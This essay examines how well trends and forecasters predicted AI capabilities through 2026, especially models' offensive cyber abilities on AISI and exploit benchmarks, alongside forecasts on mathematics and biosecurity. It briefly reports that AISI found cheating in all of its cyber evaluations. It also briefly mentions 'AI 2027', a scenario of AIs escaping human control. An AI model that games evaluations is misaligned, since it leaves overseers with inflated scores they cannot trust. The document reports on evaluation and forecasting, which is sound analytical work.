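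The more closely a sign resembles the finished attack, the better it separates the models. Haiku 4.5 triggered 5 of the 41 flaws, Opus 4.7 triggered 24 and gained some control on 12, and Mythos Preview gained some control on 35. But such signs appear late. According to Cheng and colleagues, no Claude model before Opus 4.6 made any progress toward control inside V8's sandbox, and Anthropic's staff were using an early Mythos Preview within weeks of Opus 4.6's release.

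## Did measured trends predict the 2026 jump in cyber ability?

ExploitBench's graded scores came too late to help anyone anticipate Mythos Preview's abilities. But AISI had older results, and by February 2026 it had fitted two trend lines to them. Someone who extended either line would have expected rapid progress in 2026, but less than had occurred by April.

### How AISI estimates a time horizon

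A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how the institute estimates it using capture-the-flag challenges in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It runs a model on every task, with 2.5 million tokens allowed for each, and estimates how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80 percent.

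This estimate requires a curve, because models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. A simple version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds at 50 percent of hour-long tasks and 80 percent of 15-minute tasks. Its time horizon is then an hour at one success level and a quarter of an hour at the other, so it makes sense to compare horizons only at the same level.

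AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the ones in its collection. To get a trend, it takes the models that were the most capable of their time and fits an exponential curve:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time.

### From eight months to 4.7

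In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The two rates soon lead to very different expectations. Starting from 16 minutes, they give these horizons:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
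| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |

A security team would expect models to handle eight-hour tasks in a little over three years if it used the slower rate, and in just under two if it used the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI had not offered either rate as a forecast. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the eight-month figure in December 2025, called it an "estimated upper bound" and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. An upper bound on the doubling time means progress is at least that fast, which turned out to be true. But planners can't tell from it how much sooner an ability might arrive.

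Other groups had found faster rates, one of them before AISI's first estimate. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes a June 2025 analysis that found a doubling time of about five months across five sets of tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a later study by the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a rate for software engineering from the results of METR, a nonprofit that developed the time-horizon method.

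| Estimate | Tasks | Success level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's results, since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |

Most of these rates are close together, which is encouraging, though all the groups used METR's method and would share its weaknesses. The groups agree much less about the horizons themselves. Peters put the best models' horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025. If it doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about three hours at the same success level. Most of the tenfold difference probably comes from the tests, since Peters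 gave each model only one try at a task. So a forecaster could have a good idea of how fast the horizon was growing without knowing how long it was.

### Six long tasks

AISI's estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

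These results make it hard to estimate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires knowing the task length at which a model starts to fail. A model that completes every task up to 12 hours long might have a horizon of 15 hours or 15 days. AISI could therefore tell that both models were above the trend, but not how far above.

The trend also depends on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the 4.7-month estimate moved only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. This check would not reveal an error that affected every model, such as experts consistently misjudging how long the hard tasks take. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and any cheating it missed would make scores too high.

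### The token limit changes the trend

AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens for its simulated network attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, shows that the limit affects the measured speed of progress as well as the scores.

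An agent needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. It uses on the order of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, though the 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation because it exceeds the length of any task AISI had listed in May.

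Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60 percent steeper with the higher limit. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the low limit, the steeper trend would double it every 2.9 months. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in several fields and warns that low limits may hide more ability as models advance.

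Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. Attackers can set their own token limits, so the higher limit is probably the better guide to what they could do. A forecaster who used the standard trend would have underestimated both the current danger and its growth.

The limit does not explain why Mythos Preview beat the trend, however, because AISI applied the same limit to every model. Mythos Preview may have beaten it partly by using tokens more efficiently, since it completed all six of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that newer models solve harder tasks, succeed more reliably, and solve some tasks with fewer tokens. Any of these improvements can put a model above a trend measured with a fixed limit. The averages also obscure the fact that newer models did worse than their predecessors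 on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the collection.

### Evidence since May 2026

Later results make it less likely that April's jump was an isolated break. AISI's older tests were nearly saturated, so it built harder ones. One of these, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulated networks, it has no deliberately built-in route to success.

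Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the results that AISI published in December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The newspaper quotes AISI as calling the rate of progress since April "striking" and saying it saw no evidence that progress will slow.

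A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, but he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

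Zero Energy also provides little evidence about how fast models improved. One model failed every time and its successors succeeded every time, which shows a large improvement but isn't enough to estimate a doubling time. A lack of evidence that progress will slow doesn't show that it will continue at the same rate.

### Combining many tests

A single collection of tasks can become too easy when forecasters most need it. One remedy is to combine many tests into an index using item response theory, a method from exam design. A program assigns each test a difficulty number and each model an ability number, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Researchers can then compare models evaluated on different sets of tests, provided the sets overlap enough.

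UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task has odds of 1 to 9. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9, or a 53 percent chance, and one 800 points higher has a 92 percent chance. As with the ten-step task, steady progress can produce a sharp rise in the score on any one test.

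Epoch AI built an index of this kind from about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development. Scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

On this measure, the trend would have predicted a model as capable as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, seven months later than the actual date of April. That is a fairly small error for a technology forecast, but it is large for people repairing software because it is longer than Anthropic's 135-day limit for disclosing a flaw.

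Epoch AI calculated the seven-month figure in June. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which did not exist when Anthropic announced the model. Many of the older tests were nearly saturated and barely separated it from GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. An index fitted in April would probably have shown a smaller jump.

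### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic adapted its index of general ability, whose rise sped up before Mythos Preview, from Epoch AI's. The index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic chose a turning point, fitted one straight line to the leading models before it and another to those after it, and divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means no change in speed. Anthropic tried three turning points and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

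A single strong model can produce a wide range like this. Suppose an index rises by one point a month for 21 months, and a model released three months later scores nine points higher. The table uses straight lines between the points instead of a fitted trend, but the effect is the same.

| Turning point | Points per month before | Points per month after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
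| Month 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Month 21 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The ratio rises as the turning point is placed closer to the jump, even though the scores stay the same. Anthropic's figures are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was above the company's earlier trend, but they can't show that progress had permanently become two or four times as fast. Anthropic did not know whether the faster rise would continue. It also warned that the result depended on which tests it included, and that most of them were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

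Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from earlier models. It based this on interviews with the staff involved and withheld the details because the research was commercially sensitive. If the attribution is right, at least part of the jump came from discoveries that outsiders could not have included in a trend.

### Did a larger model cause the jump?

Zvi Mowshowitz offers a simpler explanation in *Claude Mythos #3*, which is that Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and came some time after the last one. Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend after accounting for both, but regards the renewed ability to make models larger as effectively a break of its own.

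This is plausible, since larger models usually perform better and a trend drawn against release dates ignores size. But to predict the jump from model size, a forecaster in February would have needed to know that Anthropic had found a way to make a larger model worth training, and roughly when training would finish. Even then, the model's size would have suggested greater general ability, not skill with exploits in particular.

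The futurist Ramez Naam argued that Anthropic had merely caught up. In his comparison, Claude models went from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, and progress across the industry did not accelerate. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but preferred to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, because any weakness that had lowered their scores would also affect Mythos Preview.

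The better comparison depends on the forecast. Someone predicting Anthropic's next model should start from Anthropic's previous ones, while someone worried about the first dangerous model from any company needs the industry's trend. Naam's argument may hold for general ability, but it can't account for the jump in cyber ability, because AISI and Epoch AI included models from several companies in their cyber trends and Mythos Preview exceeded those too.

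### What Anthropic said in advance

Developers see new models first, so they should be able to give earlier warnings than outsiders. On March 6, Ben Asher and colleagues predicted that models' ability to exploit flaws would soon catch up with their ability to find them. The prediction came true 32 days later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Ben Asher and colleagues gave the rate of progress as their reason, but Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24. Even before then, the company had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, so it held a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, before giving staff access. The statement is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the jump from earlier models, whether or not Ben Asher and colleagues had tried the new model on exploits themselves. They also gave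 no date, so the statement would have been hard to prove wrong.

The warning could still help people who knew less. On March 30 the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack, up from almost nothing eighteen months earlier, but that none had finished it (summarized in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). By then Anthropic's staff had been using an early Mythos Preview for almost five weeks. Within days of the report, the public learned of a model that could finish such an attack. The NCSC had described public models accurately, but they were by then a poor guide to what unreleased models could do.

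Anthropic was less accurate in predicting its rivals' progress. When it announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on April 30, just over three weeks after the announcement. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview.

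Anthropic had underestimated how close OpenAI, its main rival, was, and its own trend could not have revealed this. Anthropic could argue that the models were not really similar, since GPT-5.5 was much weaker at writing exploits with a browser's defenses switched on. Even so, its estimate would have held for only a few more weeks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead even of the newer Claude Mythos 5 on the same network attack.

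Anthropic's researchers also predicted that growth in the amount models could steal from smart contracts would "plateau eventually". In their simulations, that amount had doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026 it was doubling every 0.7 months, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the plateau had not arrived.

It was reasonable to expect growth in simulated revenue to slow eventually. Revenue that doubles every 1.1 months grows about 1,900-fold in a year, and revenue that doubles every 0.7 months grows about 145,000-fold. Even at the slower rate, the $35 million that Mythos Preview took would become $67 billion in a year, far more than a test with 12 contracts could plausibly hold. Without a date, though, the prediction was of little use to anyone deciding how soon to secure a contract. Simulated revenue is also an erratic measure of skill, because one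 valuable contract can outweigh many small ones. Now that Mythos Preview has exploited all 12 contracts, growth on this test will probably slow whether or not models keep improving.

### Models that anyone can download

Restricting a model gives defenders time only until others can use a similar one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that withholding Mythos Preview delayed some particular attacks, but argues from GPT-5.5's results that the general ability had already spread. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, but safeguards would not protect against misuse of a similarly capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and modify.

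AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, but on simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

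The lag in months can be misleading when the leaders' progress speeds up. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, a model 6 months behind has a horizon about 60 percent as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure is about 40 percent. The gap in ability can therefore grow while the lag stays constant or even shrinks. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since GLM-5.2 had only caught up with a model from before that jump.

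Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July and planned to make available for download that month, made part of the same jump. UK AISI / CAISI found that it completed the 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. But it never ran code of the attacker's choice on ExploitBench, while the leading closed models did so on about half the flaws. Open-weight models had begun to catch up at attacking weakly defended networks but remained far behind at writing difficult exploits. Most attackers would gain less from the closed models than this comparison suggests, because the evaluators had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face.

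In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and May 2027. The prediction was too cautious if models with safeguards count, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surpassed Mythos Preview on exploit tests in September. If only models without safeguards count, it could still come true. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matches the leading closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. If that lag also held for exploit development, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026.

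## How well people have forecast AI abilities

A trend line only extends the past, while a well-informed person can also account for a company's plan to train a larger model or a method that has stopped working. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events. Most forecasters underestimated what the models would be able to do, but they often overestimated what people would do with them.

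### Contest problems, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several tests, including MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of mathematics contest problems. The best model then solved about 7 percent of them, and scores rose very slowly with model size. The median forecast was 52 percent by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, but a Google model reached 50 percent in 2022. On MMLU, the forecasters expected about 57 percent by the middle of 2022, but the best model scored 68 percent.

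In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt told a workshop that progress on the MATH benchmark had been much faster than predicted. The follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), adds that the true scores fell at the far upper end of the forecasters' ranges, so their forecasts had been both too low and overconfident. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

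A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
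|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One outcome that forecasters had given a 10 percent chance would be weak evidence that they forecast badly. Four out of four is stronger evidence. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models, so anyone who misjudged that improvement would have missed all of them. This makes the misses closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

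The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. Across all the questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than assuming that the trend would continue.

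### Where the forecasts were close

The most accurate forecasts came from a group with few credentials. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and most of those who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

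| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

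The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 percent on the benchmark. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* shows that this score was already above the median of the forecasts made before the announcement, a year before the date being forecast. Respondents who answered later knew o3's score and raised their forecasts, which made the combined forecast look much better.

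The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts from leading AI scientists, economists and superforecasters since 2025. They have mostly underestimated how well models would do on tests of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts in a study by the institute gave even odds that models would reach 55 percent on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94 percent by September 2026.

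Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, included his own mistakes in the review. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Yet AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025. The two surveys may have counted scores differently, but people who already expected fast progress were probably more willing to forecast a high score.

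The panel also forecast results on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one. The improvement is real, but a few lucky answers would change the score a lot. Todd gives a higher figure of 53 percent for the end of 2025, possibly for a different set of problems.

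Todd also writes that most people expected models to reach a time horizon of three hours, at an 80 percent success rate, by the end of 2026, and that a model got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* suggests that forecasters did slightly better than this, with median forecasts of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos, which was still slightly below the experts' median with more than seven months of the year left.

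### Unsolved mathematics

Researchers made a far larger error about mathematics. In December 2024, the group AI Impacts asked people who had recently published at leading AI venues when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054.

An unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem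 in mathematics. The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years, but the wait was less than two.

Other forecasters did slightly better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Two solutions in 2026 are consistent with that forecast but would have surprised anyone who held it. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. He thought a model might solve hard problems with known answers long before it had any new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

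The researchers' error may come partly from who answered the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received replies from about 10 percent, and analyzed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies, who would have seen unreleased models, were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names.

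The same researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, twelve years before their date for the mathematics problem. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the answer was 2098. The researchers probably had no settled view and guessed differently depending on how each question was worded, although a machine could in theory surpass people at everything and still fail at a problem no mathematician had solved.

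The date by which surveyed AI researchers expect machines to surpass people at every task has moved closer with each survey, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A good forecaster's revisions go in both directions, because anyone who knows that their next forecast will be earlier should change their forecast now. Four surveys of different people are weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that researchers kept adjusting too little.

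### Attacks on software and biology

Few of the forecasts that can be scored concern dangerous abilities. In AI Digest's survey, the largest miss in percentage points was on Cybench, whose tasks come from professional capture-the-flag contests. Epoch AI examined the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents thought the test was hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group misjudged the companies but may have judged the models correctly. Forecasting published results for a dangerous ability requires predicting both what models can do and what companies will publish.

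AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60 percent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 percent for the same rise in autonomy, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts' Brier score, here the average squared error, is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's judgment as well as on its models. A fourth forecast, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

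The biology forecasts are more troubling. For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters several questions, including when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants expected a model to match the top team after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the forecasts.

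More than half the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so a poor understanding of virology is unlikely to explain their error of at least five years. They probably knew less about how fast the models were improving. However, the study covered thirteen possible abilities, and the institute counted only this one as achieved and one more as probably achieved.

The median expert also gave a 0.3 percent annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 percent if models matched the top virologists. Models met that condition almost at once, so by the experts' own estimates the risk had risen fivefold. Yet when the institute later asked 77 other experts and superforecasters about such an outbreak in 2028, their median was still 0.3 percent, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.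 The second group may have disagreed with the first or trusted companies' safeguards, or people may be bad at predicting how they will react to a warning. A plan that relies on experts becoming alarmed once a model passes some test should allow for this last possibility.

### Novices in a laboratory

The same 77 people made the opposite error about how useful the models would be. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked for forecasts before the results were known. The table shows the share of novices who completed all three main tasks.

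| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded in one and four in the other. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a modest benefit, but if the true success rate had been 27 percent, about 20 people would have succeeded. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, perhaps because, after years of practice, they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

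A model can evidently answer a virologist's questions without enabling a beginner to do a virologist's work. Someone who correctly predicted a high test score would have been wrong to expect capable amateurs as a result, at least with models from the middle of 2025. Epoch AI took OpenAI's higher biological risk rating as a sign that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But the rating was OpenAI's own assessment of a later model, while the trial measured what beginners managed to do.

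The superforecasters did best in this trial and worst on AI progress in the 2022 tournament. They gave lower estimates than the experts both times. Forecasting low makes them less accurate when models improve quickly and more accurate when a practical task turns out to be difficult, so it would be risky to rely on one group for both kinds of question.

### Company leaders and "AI 2027"

People who run AI companies have mostly expected too much too soon. Todd calls them only a little too optimistic and suggests assuming that what they predict for six months' time will happen in six to eighteen months. His description is fair for short predictions, but the correction can triple the waiting time. Under the same rule, a three-year prediction could come true six years late. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026),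 names Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as someone who had wrongly expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to exist by now.

Kokotajlo was the lead author of "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and grow rapidly beyond human control. Todd cites an assessment by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would arrive three to ten months late. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

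We should expect some lateness because the scenario describes the single most likely course of events. Suppose a story depends on five independent developments, each with an 80 percent chance of arriving on time. The most likely single outcome is that all five arrive on time, but its probability is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A reader who treats the story's date as a forecast will therefore usually find it too early.

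### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo's earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he predicted that companies would train models to write notes to themselves before answering, and would then connect several models that call on one another and check one another's work, much like the agents of 2025. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026 and training runs costing over $100 million by 2023. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, but dated them two years too late. He expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots regularly in 2026, and he told Collier that the true number was in the billions.

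He made his main predictions by asking what engineers would obviously try next with the technology they had, and admits that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He was wrong about some details of how AI would advance. He expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used programming, mathematics and web research. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did.

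Kokotajlo's largest error was in predicting harm. His essay predicted large amounts of AI propaganda from 2024 and an internet split into separate systems for different political groups. He concedes that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks hidden manipulation could be more common than anyone can measure. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, he correctly predicted better models but assumed that propagandists would make full use of them.

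The essay is the best evidence here that a person can foresee several years in advance which abilities will appear. But it is only one essay, and people remember it because it came true. Many others speculated about AI in 2021, and those who were wrong don't get interviewed about their predictions. Kokotajlo and Collier do not mention attacks on software when they go through the essay's successes and failures.

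### Why forecasters were wrong

Todd attributes his errors partly to having placed many forecasts halfway between an old trend and a new, faster one. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. Forecasting this way leads to large errors when growth is exponential. Suppose a quantity used to double every year and now doubles every six months. Over two years, it would grow 4-fold at the old rate and 16-fold at the new one. Someone who assumes one and a half doublings a year will forecast 8-fold growth, half the true figure if the new rate holds.

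Averaging is still a sensible way to choose a single number when both trends seem equally likely, but it is a mistake to treat the average as the most likely result. A forecaster who had written "either 4 or 16" would have warned people that 16 was possible. Hundreds of forecasters can also all guess too low because they share the same doubt about the same trend, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

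A second mistake is to treat every percentage point as the same amount of progress. A model that improves from 2 to 4 percent has doubled the number of problems it can solve, even though the rise looks small. If its odds of success double every six months, a model that starts at 2 percent reaches 57 percent after three years. Someone who instead adds two points every six months expects 14 percent. On Cybench, AI Digest's respondents in effect expected the odds to triple in a year, but they rose more than eightfold.

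Knowing how benchmark scores tend to rise does not guarantee a good forecast. For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but the median forecast was 7 points too high. Epoch AI thought their arguments were sound and could not fully explain why the result fell short of the forecast.

The record of AI forecasts probably makes forecasters look worse than they are, because events that come early can be scored sooner than events that come late. Suppose forecasters are asked when AI will do each of 100 things, and they answer 2030 every time. Half of the events happen before 2030 and half after. Anyone who checks in 2026 can score only the events that have already happened, all of which came earlier than forecast. The forecasters would seem to have underestimated AI every time, even though half of the events will come later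 than they forecast.

This selection effect applies to the virology result, the Olympiad gold medal and the unsolved mathematics problems, all of which people noticed because they came early. In the 2022 tournament, only 38 of 172 questions had known answers when the institute scored them. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid the problem because they can be scored on that date whether progress is fast or slow. AI Digest's survey asked such questions, and its errors were smaller and went in both directions. Selection cannot explain all the errors, however, because Steinhardt's contest also used fixed dates and its forecasts were far too low. An event that arrives within two years when forecasters expected it to take 29 would be remarkable even after allowing for the questions still open.

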